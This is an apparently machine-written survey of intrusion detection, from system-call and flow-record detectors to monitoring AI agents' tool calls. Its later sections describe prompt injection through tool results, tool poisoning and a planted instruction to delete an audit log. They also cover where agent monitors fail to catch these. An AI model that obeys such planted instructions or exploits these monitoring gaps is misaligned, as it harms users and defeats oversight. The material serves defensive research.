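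During an attack on `fdformat`, this detector flagged an overlong argument at the start and then several of the calls that followed. One of those later calls had normal arguments but came after a call that it had never followed in training, so a detector that examined only arguments would have accepted it. Alarms of this kind also help an administrator tell whether the attack succeeded.

Maggi and colleagues tested the detector on 15 attack runs against newer versions of two programs, `eject` and the archiving tool `bsdtar`. It detected every run with the Markov chain, but without it the detection rate fell to 88% for `bsdtar` and zero for `eject`. The Markov chain mattered less for `eject` than the zero suggests, because the attack was visible in a very long argument and the chain only improved the alarm threshold. The detector raised false alarms in 1.6% of the harmless `bsdtar` runs and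 none of the `eject` runs. Two programs are too few to show how well the method would work on others.

The detector processed between about 12,000 and 22,000 calls a second, which is enough for a server that makes a few thousand. Learning needed more resources, including up to about 700 megabytes of memory. The encoding heavily simplifies some arguments to keep the groups manageable. For the command line of a newly started program, it stores only the range of normal lengths, so that part of the detector cannot distinguish two commands of the same length.

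### Where in the program a call came from

The other way to separate different uses of a call is to record its calling context. When one function calls another, the computer stores the address at which the first function should continue afterwards. The call stack holds these addresses, and the list of them identifies the route through the program that led to a system call. In their 2007 study, Mutz and colleagues read this list at every monitored call and trained separate argument models for each combination of route and call. Their system also raises an alarm when it encounters a combination that never occurred in training.

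This is useful only if different parts of a program use different arguments. To find out, they counted in how many contexts each set of argument values appeared, added up the counts for each type of call, and compared the total with the lowest and highest totals possible:

Q = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In one example, a program opens three files three times each, from three contexts. One file appears in all three contexts and the other two appear in one each, so the number of contexts per file adds up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The lowest possible total is 3 and the highest is 9, so Q is (5 − 3)/(9 − 3), or one third. A Q of 0 means the contexts separate the arguments as well as possible. For nine real programs on ten computers in a university laboratory, the average Q was 0.063 and the highest was 0.169.

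The researchers then recorded these programs for 64 days and used the last 18 for testing. Argument models without context raised 12,956 false alarms on 44.8 million calls, a rate of 0.029%. Adding context reduced the false alarms to 4,860, or 0.011%, which is still about 270 a day across the ten machines. Many were repeats that an administrator could deal with together.

The benefit varied widely between programs. False alarms fell from 2,962 to none for `idmapd`, which translates user names for shared file systems, but rose from 1,931 to 2,084 for the remote login program `sshd`. Splitting the training data among many contexts leaves fewer examples for each model, so a harmless but unfamiliar value is more likely to trigger an alarm. For `sshd`, 652 alarms came from logins by people who had not logged in during training.

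Mutz and colleagues also carried out three attacks. The table includes their assessment of what a sequence detector would have done, although they did not run one.

| Attack | Order of calls | Arguments | Arguments and calling context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a command shell through a homework submission program | Would catch it | Missed | Caught |
| Falsifying the same program's log | Would miss it | Missed | Caught |
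| Starting a command shell through a web server | Not assessed | Missed | Caught |

The argument models missed the first attack because the homework program normally starts other programs, such as a compression tool, so starting a shell didn't look unusual enough. It was unusual only at that point in the program. The second attack changed data but not the order of calls, and the argument that revealed it was abnormal only in its context. Three attacks are too few to establish a detection rate, but they show that arguments are not a full substitute for the order of calls, since a sequence detector would have caught one attack that the plain argument models missed.

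In a benchmark that did almost nothing except make system calls, recording that included reading the call stack took up to about twice as long as ordinary recording when the stack had fewer than 40 levels, and longer with deeper stacks. The slowdown would be smaller in a normal program, which spends much more of its time on other work.

The detector monitored 36 types of call, which again didn't include those for reading or writing data or connecting to other machines. It ignored file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files, because their meaning can change from one run to the next. The researchers also excluded programs written in languages such as Perl and Python. The call stack of such a program mainly reflects the interpreter that runs it, so it would reveal little about a Python script started by an AI agent.

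### Detectors that follow files and connections

Detectors based on system call names alone remained common, partly because of the available data. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues attribute a flurry of research on system calls to public data sets. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Resource-Aware Behavior Reconstruction and Hierarchical Semantic Learning Framework* that many of the most widely used sets, such as ADFA-LD, contain only the names. They also review newer approaches, including those of El Khairi and colleagues (2022), who combined calls with file paths, and Araujo and Vieira (2025), who built graphs from categories of calls.

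Tao and colleagues address a different weakness of the sliding window. A computer runs many processes and threads at once, and their calls are interleaved in the recording. Neighbouring calls may therefore be unrelated, and two steps of the same attack may be far apart. In one ransomware sample, one thread read a file and another overwrote it, with unrelated calls in between.

Their software sorts the calls by the file, network connection or other resource that they act on. To do this, it needs the file descriptors that Mutz and colleagues had ignored. It records which resource a descriptor refers to when a program opens the resource, and updates the record when the program copies the descriptor, passes it to another process or closes it. This produces a separate sequence of calls for each resource, in which the ransomware's reading and overwriting appear together. A neural network then combines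 these sequences for each process and accounts for how the processes are related.

The team tested the system on 1,309 harmless and 329 malicious samples that they had collected themselves. The system caught 99.2% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.46%. One of the four competing methods caught 99.5%, but its false positive rate was about three times as high. A fifth of the samples were attacks. If only one in 1,000 were, the same rates would mean that about 18% of alarms were real.

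In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues isolated the effect of sorting by giving simple classifiers short sequences of calls, either in the original order or sorted by resource. For sequences of four calls, sorting raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's F1 score from 0.29 to 0.77. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. Sorting also made classification about three times as fast, because it removed many accidental combinations. When the classifiers received only single calls, which have no order to restore, all four did better with the unsorted data.

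The recordings contain arguments, but most of that information doesn't reach the classifier. The software uses the arguments to group related calls, then passes on the pattern of call names for each resource and the resource's type, such as a file or a network address. It omits which file or address was involved and what the program wrote. A word processor that reads a document and saves a new version may produce much the same pattern for that file as ransomware that encrypts it. The detector would have to distinguish them by other signs, such as what else the process did.

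Provenance graphs retain more of these identities. According to Tao and colleagues, each graph combines the processes, files and network endpoints in a recording with the dependencies between them. If a process reads a file, the graph links the two. Detectors that use these graphs include Unicorn (2020) and Kairos (2024). The links can connect events too far apart for any sliding window to cover. Suppose a browser saves a file on Monday, a user runs it on Thursday, and the resulting process opens the customer list on Friday and contacts an unknown server. These events form one path in the graph, even with millions of unrelated calls between them.

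But a link between a process and a file doesn't include the data that passed between them. If a process reads fifty files and then sends a message, the graph connects all fifty to the message, although the process may have used only one. The graph also doesn't show why the process acted, though Zheng and colleagues' system partly supplies this information from the agent's messages. In the email example, both runs produce the same path, from `customers.csv` through the mail program to the mail server.

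## Network traffic reduced to flow records

A network monitor reads packets rather than system calls. Packets are the small units in which computers send data to each other. Each has a header, with addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which is the content itself. Storing every packet is too expensive on a busy network, so many operators keep flow records, each of which summarises a series of packets in one row.

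*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), an internet standard, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass one point in the network within a certain time and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that direct packets to the right program on each machine), and the protocol that delivers the packets. A flow record usually contains these properties and measurements such as the total number of bytes.

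### How ten packets become two rows

Suppose a customer opens the page for product 42 in an online shop, over an unencrypted connection. The browser and the shop's server exchange ten packets to connect, send the request, return the page and disconnect. The five traditional properties describe only one direction of a connection, so the recorder writes one row for each direction. The rows appear here as columns.

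| Field | Browser to shop | Shop to browser |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Customer's | Shop's |
| Destination address | Shop's | Customer's |
| Source port | 51000 | 80 |
| Destination port | 80 | 51000 |
| Protocol | TCP | TCP |
| Packets | 6 | 4 |
| Bytes | 720 | 2,512 |
| Duration | 0.12 seconds | 0.10 seconds |

The flow record omits the payload, including the number 42. In an SQL injection attack, the request contains a database command where the shop expects something like a product number. This might change the byte count in the first column by a few dozen, but ordinary requests vary by more than that.

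The flow record also omits the order of events within the exchange. The shop's four packets had 60, 1,500, 900 and 52 bytes, and any other order would give the same total. Some recorders add statistics, and *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) lists the average packet size, the average gap between packets and the percentage of packets with a particular flag. The average size here is 628 bytes, although no packet was close to that size.

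The rows also don't show how the shop's software interpreted the request, which determines whether an injected command runs or only produces an error page. The effects are sometimes visible in the size of the reply. A command that made the shop return its whole customer table might increase the reply from 2,512 bytes to several megabytes, but one that changed a price could return an ordinary page.

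These fields have little to do with catching attackers. *Flow Monitoring Explained* (Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, 2014) traces the best-known format, Cisco's NetFlow, to a method for forwarding packets faster. A network device worked out where to send the first packet of a flow, stored the answer, and reused it for the rest. Cisco only later discovered that the stored information was useful in itself. According to *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025), NetFlow is still mainly a tool for managing networks, but using it for intrusion detection requires no extra computation because so many devices already support it.

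### Why operators keep flows instead of packets

Flow records take up far less space than the packets they summarize. *Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection by Machine Learning* (2021), a case study of one institution's network, reports that a 250-megabyte capture contained about 2 million packets but only about 15,000 flows. Hofstede and colleagues estimate that flow records reduce the data to around 1/2000 of its original size. At that ratio, the 2.1 terabytes that passed between the University of Twente and the Dutch research network in one day would shrink to about a gigabyte. The ratio depends on the traffic, since a flow of two packets leaves little to merge. In *Advancing Network Monitoring with Packet-Level Records and Selective Flow Aggregation* (2025), Fink, Kunze and colleagues replayed four recordings of internet backbone traffic, and the flow records took up 0.4% to about 1% of the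 original bandwidth.

Encryption strengthens the case for flow records, because the monitor can't read an encrypted payload but can still read the addresses, sizes and times. Adding a field for the payload wouldn't help unless somebody decrypted the traffic or put a recorder on one of the machines at either end.

Flow records are also less intrusive, since they traditionally contain nothing that people wrote or read, though they still show who contacted whom and when. Hofstede and colleagues observe that this advantage is fading as manufacturers add information about applications to the records. *On High-Speed Flow-based Intrusion Detection using Snort-compatible Signatures* (Erlacher and Dressler, 2022) describes recorders that include selected parts of the payload, which a monitor can compare with descriptions of known attacks. For unencrypted traffic, that would restore some of the information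 lost in the shop example.

Depending on its settings, a recorder may send a flow record only after the connection closes or a time limit expires, which Fink and colleagues warn can delay detection by several minutes. Recorders can also fail under load, particularly when there are many short flows. Network operators at RWTH Aachen University told the team that their commercial equipment sometimes struggled with the university's traffic and produced no records.

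### Attacks that change volume or timing

Flow records work well for detecting attacks that consist of unusual amounts or patterns of traffic. *An overview of IP flow based intrusion detection* (2010) covers methods for finding scans, worms, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine until it can't serve its users.

In a scan, one machine tries many addresses or ports to find out what is running there. A thousand attempts might leave a thousand flow records of one or two packets each. None of these records is suspicious alone, since failed connections are common, but few ordinary machines produce a thousand of them in a minute. A detector therefore has to compare records, which the 2021 case study did by counting how often each flow's values occurred in other traffic from the same source within two seconds. The packets' content would add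 little, because a scan's packets are often nearly empty.

Summarising traffic can also help detection. According to the same case study, some attacks become visible only when a detector considers the packets of a session together.

Fink and colleagues consider flow monitoring generally less effective against slow attacks and "semantic" ones, whose harm lies in what the traffic means. Their example of a slow attack is a form of denial of service that uses short, periodic bursts. Its average volume is low, and averaging over several minutes hides the bursts. *XG-NID* (2024), which describes a detector that combines flows with payloads, gives SQL injection and malware distribution as examples of attacks whose flows can look harmless. The detector includes a separate analysis of the payload text because explanations based on flow data alone didn't reveal what was malicious.

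### Flows and payloads on the same attacks

*Tracking Temporal Evolution of Network Activity for Botnet Detection* (2019) reports that Haddadi and colleagues directly compared C4.5 decision trees trained on characteristics of packet payloads with ones trained on ordinary flow statistics. The test data came from CTU-13, a public collection of 13 recordings of botnet traffic. The true positive and true negative rates were very high, often above 0.99.

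So losing the payload doesn't always matter much. The 13 content fields in Gu and colleagues' connection records likewise made no measured difference. But botnets are relatively easy to detect from flow records, because an infected computer tends to contact unusual addresses at regular intervals or send large amounts of traffic, which leaves signs in both kinds of data. An injected database command may leave no sign in the flow record.

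Rates above 0.99 are also less impressive than they sound, because a true negative rate of 0.99 means a false positive rate of 1%. That would be 150 false alarms if all 15,000 flows in that 250-megabyte capture were harmless. Encryption defeats detectors that need the payload, while detectors that use flow statistics depend on the botnet's packet sizes and timing staying close to what they were in training.

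Fink and colleagues instead tested the effect of losing detail about individual packets. They used Kitsune, an anomaly detector designed for full packets, and a recording of the Mirai malware flooding a local network with ARP requests, which ask which machine has a given address. One recorder merged about 1,500 requests into each flow record. The team's own recorder, HybridMon, wrote a short record for every packet, with the same fields.

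| Input to Kitsune | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that were real | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full packets | 0.939 | 0.999 | 0.936 |
| One record per packet | 0.523 | 0.991 | 0.923 |
| Flow records | 0.499 | 0.321 | 0.486 |

The team concludes from the last two columns that records of individual packets can improve detection. The balanced accuracy doesn't support this, because both kinds of record score close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. The other two measures depend on the share of records that are attacks, which changes drastically when 1,500 attack packets are merged into one record.

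Kitsune's scores on the flow records imply that it flagged nearly all of them and that about a third were attacks. If its scores on the per-packet records are right, about 99% of those were attacks, and Kitsune also flagged most of the harmless ones. Flagging every per-packet record would have given an F1 score of about 0.995, higher than Kitsune's 0.923.

For one detector and one attack, accuracy was still much lower with either kind of record than with full packets. Part of the drop may be due to the detector. A flow record normally includes a packet count, so a simple rule that flags 1,500 requests in one flow might have caught the flood. Fink and colleagues call for tests with more detectors and data sets.

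### When the monitor and the machine disagree

Even a recorder that keeps all packets doesn't necessarily record what the receiving machine did with them. Packets can arrive twice, out of order or not at all. If a packet is lost between the recorder and the machine, the sender transmits it again, and the recorder counts it twice although the machine received it once. The byte count in the flow record is then higher than the amount of data the program received.

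This is usually harmless, but Ptacek and Newsham showed in 1998 that a monitor and the machine it protects can interpret the same packets differently, so a record may describe an exchange that never took place on that machine. Communication standards leave some details open, and operating systems handle them differently. A monitor that reads only the packets can't always tell how the machine interpreted them. Two different outcomes can therefore have the same record, even if it contains every byte.

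To remove the ambiguity, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed a "normaliser" in 2001, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites ambiguous packets so that they have only one interpretation. It has to process all the traffic and may disturb legitimate connections. In *Active Mapping* (2003), Shankar and Paxson left the traffic unchanged and gave the monitor a profile, built in advance, of how each machine on the network handles ambiguous packets. The profile goes out of date when somebody replaces or updates a machine. The open-source monitor Suricata lets administrators specify which operating system runs at which addresses, so that it can interpret packets as those machines would.

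These methods help a monitor reassemble the packets as the machine would, but they don't show what the shop's database did with the resulting text, and they don't decrypt anything. For that, the monitor needs information from the machine itself. *FlowSH* (Durão, Branco and colleagues, 2026) uses machine learning to pick out unusual flows, then searches the web server's logs, which contain the decrypted requests, for text similar to known attacks. In a test network with several automated attack tools, it detected 70% of the SQL injection attacks that ModSecurity, a widely used filter for web requests, had missed.

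That figure is a share of the attacks that one other product missed, so it doesn't give the system's overall detection rate. It does suggest that an endpoint log can supply what a flow record lacks. But if an injection arrives in a flow that looks ordinary, the first stage may not select that flow, and the search of the logs would come too late or not happen at all. The logs also have their own schema. Many web servers by default record the address of the requested page but not the text that a user submits through a form.

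### Why anomaly detectors struggle outside the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but few operators used them. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson tried to explain why by comparing intrusion detection with tasks where machine learning had succeeded, such as recommending products and recognising printed characters. They found several differences.

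Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. An anomaly detector has to find unfamiliar traffic using only examples of normal traffic, and these have to cover nearly everything normal. That is hard because the volume, the mix of applications and the length of connections vary greatly even within one network. Averaging over longer periods makes the traffic look steadier but also hides short attacks.

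Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's output and what an operator needs to know. The detector reports that something is unusual, and the operator has to decide whether it is harmful, which often depends on local policy. The gap is especially wide with flow records. Suppose a detector flags a computer for sending two gigabytes to a new address at three in the morning. This could be theft or the first run of a new backup service, and the record contains nothing to show which.

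They advised starting from a particular kind of attack and explaining why the chosen features should reveal it. By that standard, flow records are well suited to detecting scans but poorly suited to detecting SQL injection. They didn't reject machine learning, and their argument applies less to detectors trained on labelled attacks to find similar ones.

More recent work suggests that the gap between laboratory and practice persists. Viegas reports that existing machine learning methods for classifying traffic failed under realistic conditions, in experiments with more than 30 terabytes of real traffic from ten years and nine intrusion detection data sets. Traffic changes over time, so a model can make more errors in use than it did in testing. *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Spanos and Kantzavelou, 2026) calls the near-perfect performance of such systems an illusion, and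 *ConCap* (2025) attributes most criticisms of the field to poor test data.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules security teams use, reports that many teams still rely heavily on descriptions of known attacks. These descriptions often refer to the payload. *Unified Host and Network Data Set* (2017), the paper accompanying Los Alamos National Laboratory's release of its network's flow records for research, noted that the records lacked the payload data on which most commercial intrusion detection systems were based.

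*SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, 2026) finds that decades of research have had little visible effect on how organisations defend their networks. Apruzzese blames a misunderstanding of how intrusion detection systems work in practice. Some researchers, for instance, evaluate a detector without running experiments in any network, even an artificial one.

Security staff also review high-level reports, not individual flagged samples as many evaluations implicitly assume. A thousand flagged flows from one scan might become a single report, and the 150 false alarms in the earlier calculation might become five reports or fifty, depending on how the system groups them. The error rate per flow record is therefore a poor guide to the staff's workload unless the evaluation also includes the grouping.

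## Tool calls recorded without the content of their arguments and results

Many of an AI agent's tools run on other companies' servers, where the agent's operator can't record system calls or read logs. The operator can still record the tool calls, but the usefulness of those records depends largely on whether they include the arguments and results.

### The standard record of a tool call

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provides the closest thing to a common format for these records. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs report their own activity. It uses the term "span" for the record of one operation, with a name, a start time, a duration and a list of fields. The table lists the fields for a tool call and shows their values for the email with the customer list.

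| Field | Requirement | Value for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | `execute_tool` |
| Tool name | Required since version 1.41, recommended before | `send_email` |
| Error type | Required if the call fails | None |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | An arbitrary code |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | "Send an email" |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | `function` |
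| Arguments | Opt-in | Absent |
| Result | Opt-in | Absent |

The span is the same whether the file goes to Dana or to the outsider, apart from the arbitrary code and small differences in timing.

"Opt-in" means the recording software omits a field unless the operator switches it on. The conventions leave content out by default mainly because it can be sensitive and bulky. An operator who wants the content can put it in the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. In the second case, a monitor that reads only the spans still lacks the content. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by a database company, reports that most teams end up storing content separately in production, but gives no figures.

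Arguments are hard to record in a fixed schema because each tool takes different ones. OpenTelemetry solves this with a single arguments field that accepts any structure. The schema can therefore hold the content, but a setting determines whether a monitor receives it.

The default span doesn't include the length of the reply, but a monitor can estimate it roughly from the records of the model's own activity, which normally include the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model read and wrote. In an example from Greptime, the model's input is 1,523 tokens before it queries an order database and 2,841 tokens afterward. The model wrote 42 of the additional tokens itself, so the database's reply probably accounts for most of the other 1,276. Like the byte count in a flow record, this indicates how much data came back but not what it contained.

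OpenTelemetry's format is still changing. Version 1.41, which was current in May 2026, made the tool name compulsory and left arguments and results as opt-in fields. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, describes the conventions there as still in development. Recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier keeps producing the old format unless the operator chooses the new one, so records may not match the latest conventions.

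Researchers have trained detectors on OpenTelemetry records. Zavrak cites one detector that raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data and another, based on 16 features of each recording, that detected up to 98% of failures. Neither figure isolates the effect of leaving out the content.

### Attacks on arguments, results and tool descriptions

Attacks on tool calls differ in what they alter. In argument manipulation, the agent calls a normal tool with a value that serves the attacker, such as a different file path. In result manipulation, a compromised server returns a false reply. Zavrak gives the example of a safety check whose answer changes from true to false. In a tool description attack, usually called tool poisoning, an attacker alters the text that tells the agent what a tool does. MCPTox, a set of tests for tool poisoning, covers 353 tools on 45 servers.

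| What the attack alters | What can stay the same in the default record | Where the change could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Tool names, their order, and whether each call succeeded | The arguments field, if the operator has switched it on |
| Results | The tool name and the success of the call | The result field, if the operator has switched it on |
| Tool descriptions | The names of the tools and the success of the calls | The description field, but only for tools that the agent calls |

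An attack can involve more than one of these. In the email example, the planted instructions arrive in the result of a mailbox search and then affect the arguments of the call that sends the email.

Recording the altered content doesn't always expose the attack. "False" is a normal reply from a safety check, so a monitor would need another source for the correct answer. An agent might also read an altered description of one tool and then misuse a different tool, whose span would contain its own, unaltered description. A separate field can hold the definitions of all the tools available to the agent, but OpenTelemetry advises against filling it by default because it can be large.

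The MindGuard detector avoids this problem by reading the model's attention weights, internal values that indicate which parts of its input the model is using. According to Zavrak, MindGuard detected tool poisoning with an average precision of 94% to 99%. Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are real across different thresholds. But a company that rents access to someone else's model usually can't read its attention weights.

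### Metadata and content compared on the same sessions

Zavrak measured how much worse detection gets without the content. The main data were 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones from RAS-Eval, a public security test with 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. Zavrak's detector classified each session after it had ended, and was tested only on tasks absent from its training data, because overlapping tasks inflate scores.

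The detector was a neural network that received each session as a graph, with one node for each tool call and links between related calls. The metadata encoding gave each node 36 numbers. Of these, 34 identified the tool, with a 1 for the tool in use and a 0 for each of the others, and the remaining two were the hash of the arguments and the length of the reply. The content encoding gave each node 768 numbers computed from the text of the arguments and the reply.

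The AUROC was 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. The experiment doesn't quite establish Zavrak's inference that no detector could recover the missing signal from the metadata. Zavrak reports metadata scores only for neural networks, although tree-based methods did better than the networks when both had the content. The metadata score also varied a lot between the three runs (standard deviation 0.106). On other attacks, Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector reached 0.879 without any text, so how much a monitor loses without content depends partly on which attacks it faces.

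The exact size of the gap is unclear because Zavrak attributes the 0.640 to one type of network in one place and to another type elsewhere. With content, those two types scored 0.917 and 0.891, so the gap is at least 0.25 either way. If anything, the metadata encoding had a slight advantage over a true record of metadata, because Zavrak's software read the content to find some of the links in the graph. It linked two calls if text from one reply reappeared in the arguments of a later call.

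The better scores achieved with content would still mean many false alarms in practice. XGBoost, the best tree-based method, caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the harmless sessions. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were attacks, it would catch about 19 of them and raise about 70 false alarms. Only about one alarm in five would be real. In RAS-Eval, by contrast, 86% of the sessions are attacks.

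### Why a hash of the arguments reveals so little

The metadata encoding includes a hash of the arguments, a number below 10,000. Suppose the email to Dana gives 4,117 and the email to the outsider gives 8,902. The emails don't collide, but nothing about 8,902 is suspicious, since the outsider's address could equally well have given 4,118.

Before passing each hash to the network, the software scales it to a value between 0 and 1, so the network receives 0.4117 and 0.8902. Neural networks tend to treat similar values alike, which makes sense for lengths or temperatures, but similar hashes don't indicate that the original data is similar.

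A hash can show that something has changed. If the agent sent Dana the same file with the same message every week, the detector would keep receiving the hash 4,117, and any other number would be new. But a new date in the subject line changes the hash as much as a new recipient does. In Zavrak's test, the detector also hadn't trained on the tasks, so it was unlikely to recognise many of the hashes.

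Accidental matches are also common. Among about 120 different calls, it is more likely than not that two share a hash. If a detector had learned the hashes of 1,000 harmless calls, nearly 10% of new calls, harmful or not, would match one of them. A longer hash would practically eliminate these matches but would still contain no usable information about what the arguments mean.

The reply length isn't much help either in the safety check example. "True" has four characters and "false" has five, and the encoding divides the length by its cap of 10,000 characters, so the encoded lengths differ by 0.0001.

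### What content features lose

Content features also omit information. Zavrak used a small language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a detector can interpret arguments that weren't in its training data. But the list is the same length for a one-word reply and a full page, and it can't preserve every detail of the page. It also covers only the first 512 characters.

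For the tree-based methods, Zavrak then merged all the calls in a session into one list containing the average and the maximum of each number. This discards the order of the calls. Averaging also dilutes changes, so in a session of ten calls, a change to one call moves the average only a tenth as far. The tree-based methods still beat the networks, which suggests that the order of calls wasn't very informative in this data.

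Zavrak also reports how many attacks of each kind the network caught in one of the three runs:

| What the attack altered | Sessions in the test | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 57 | 21 (36.8%) |
| Results only | 77 | 63 (81.8%) |
| Both | 527 | 458 (86.9%) |

The network therefore missed nearly two thirds of the attacks that altered only the arguments. According to Zavrak, this happens because replacing one value, such as a file path, changes the embedding so little that the result can fall within normal variation. With only 57 sessions, the true detection rate is uncertain, but even an optimistic estimate of about 50% is far below the other two.

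Hashes and embeddings have almost opposite weaknesses. Any edit to the arguments changes the hash completely, whether or not the edit matters. An embedding reflects the general meaning of the arguments but may barely change when an unfamiliar address replaces Dana's. With the text itself, a monitor could look up the address in the firm's list of contacts.

The overall detection rate in this run was about 82%, mostly because four fifths of the attacks altered both arguments and results. If the three kinds of attack had been equally common, the rate would have been about 69%.

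The data may exaggerate the benefit of content, because all the attacked sessions used the same language model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones used eight different models. A detector that reads the text could learn to recognise GLM-4-Flash's style instead of the attacks. Zavrak found that metadata did not reveal the model, but could not rule out that content did, because too few harmless sessions used GLM-4-Flash to allow a comparison. The low detection rate for altered arguments is mildly reassuring. Those sessions also used GLM-4-Flash, so a detector that relied mainly on its style should have caught more of them.

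Results were weaker on ATBench, a collection of 999 sessions, about half of them attacks. The network's AUROC was 0.762, and the best tree-based method reached 0.784. That method caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 21% of the harmless sessions. Zavrak attributes the difficulty to subtler attacks and shorter sessions, which typically had two or three tool calls. The comparison between metadata and content covered only RAS-Eval, so the gap could be larger or smaller on ATBench.

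Scores were highest, up to 0.986, when Zavrak merged the two data sets and added 832 harmless sessions from a third source. Zavrak warns against taking this as evidence that more varied data improves detection, because the added sessions came from a different agent framework, which the detector may have learned to recognise.

### Checking whether calls are consistent with each other

Some harmful calls look normal on their own but don't fit the calls around them. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of calls and the tools' inputs and outputs to find such inconsistencies. It gets this information from a gateway that the agent's calls pass through. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which are often confidential.

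One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then consults the tools of the relevant departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, it might consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. From many normal sessions, the system infers that the order of the departments doesn't matter, and it splits each session into shorter sequences with one department each. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics.

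The system raises an alarm when a new session contains a sequence never seen in normal sessions. If all the sequences are familiar, it then checks the conditions. A session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check, even though the order of calls is normal. A record of tool names alone would show which department the agent consulted, but not the symptom that made it the wrong one.

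For the hospital agent and another that handles purchase requests, Liu and colleagues created 150 abnormal sessions with actions in an unfamiliar order and 150 with actions in a familiar order but inconsistent content. The table shows the results for the hospital agent when the language model was DeepSeek-V3.

| Detector | Unfamiliar order, caught (of 150) | Familiar order, inconsistent content, caught (of 150) | F1 score |
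|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 120 | 113 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 141 | 148 | 0.965 |

The reported scores imply about ten false alarms in roughly 300 harmless sessions. For the purchasing agent, the best F1 score was 0.936.

These results show that a monitor with access to the content can catch abnormal sessions whose order of calls is normal. They don't show how much worse it would do without the content, because Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method but not the text. For instance, without the summarised conditions, their monitor still caught about 275 of the 300 abnormal sessions. Only 150 of them had an unfamiliar order, so it must still have been using the content in some way.

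The improvement over DeepSeek-V3 alone comes instead from knowledge of how this particular agent normally behaves. This approach suits agents with a fairly fixed workflow, like the two in the test. A general office assistant might produce new but harmless sequences every day.

Liu and colleagues also tried the system at a technology company whose security team attacked one of the company's own agents. The system detected 132 of 140 attacks that disturbed the agent's usual sequence of steps. A record of tool names would have revealed that one attack swapped the last two steps, but only the content showed that it also replaced an ordinary link with a script. Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate for this trial.

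### Searching the arguments for known patterns

Zavrak's detector reviews a session only after it has ended, when any harm is already done. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the arguments before the tool runs. In one of its examples, an agent that should summarise customer feedback follows a planted instruction and sends a database command that would delete an audit log. The tool name is the same as for an ordinary query, so the problem is visible only in the arguments.

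The monitor extracts all text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns. The patterns cover leaks of personal data and attacks such as injected database commands and attempts to read password files. The monitor gives the content priority over the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name doesn't lower the assessed risk. Depending on the result, it allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. If there is too much text to extract, it treats the call as suspicious.

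In tests, the monitor blocked all 48 attacks and raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries with conditions joined by "or", a pattern that also occurs in injection attacks. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the second or more a language model typically takes to respond.

Catching all 48 attacks is weaker evidence of the monitor's reliability than it appears. Yuan and colleagues based the attacks on documented techniques, and their patterns are designed to match the same kinds of techniques, so the test mainly confirms that the patterns work as intended. They acknowledge that the monitor may miss new variants. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of attacks, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

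The false positive rate of 1.2% is per call. If the errors were independent, a session of 20 calls would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate would also be higher for an agent that mainly queries databases.

Patterns work best when harmful arguments have a distinctive form. The email to the outsider has an ordinary address and file name, just like the one to Dana, so a general pattern that matched one would match the other. The monitor also can't check a tool's result, because it decides before the tool runs. If a server returns a false result, the monitor can catch the problem only at the agent's next call, whose arguments may look normal.

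### Valid arguments with the wrong value

Arguments can be wrong without any attack, for example when a model enters the wrong date for a flight. Passing text where the tool expects a number often causes an error, which the default OpenTelemetry record would include. If the date is valid but incorrect, the record shows a successful call. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) note in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* that standard logging might not capture errors in which an argument has the right type but the wrong value.

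One study tested 18 language models on 750 tool-calling tasks each and sorted their mistakes into categories. The four largest models, with 70 billion parameters each, made mistakes in about 9% to 15% of the tasks. Wrong values, which are the hardest errors to find in a log, accounted for between 39% and 56% of those mistakes.

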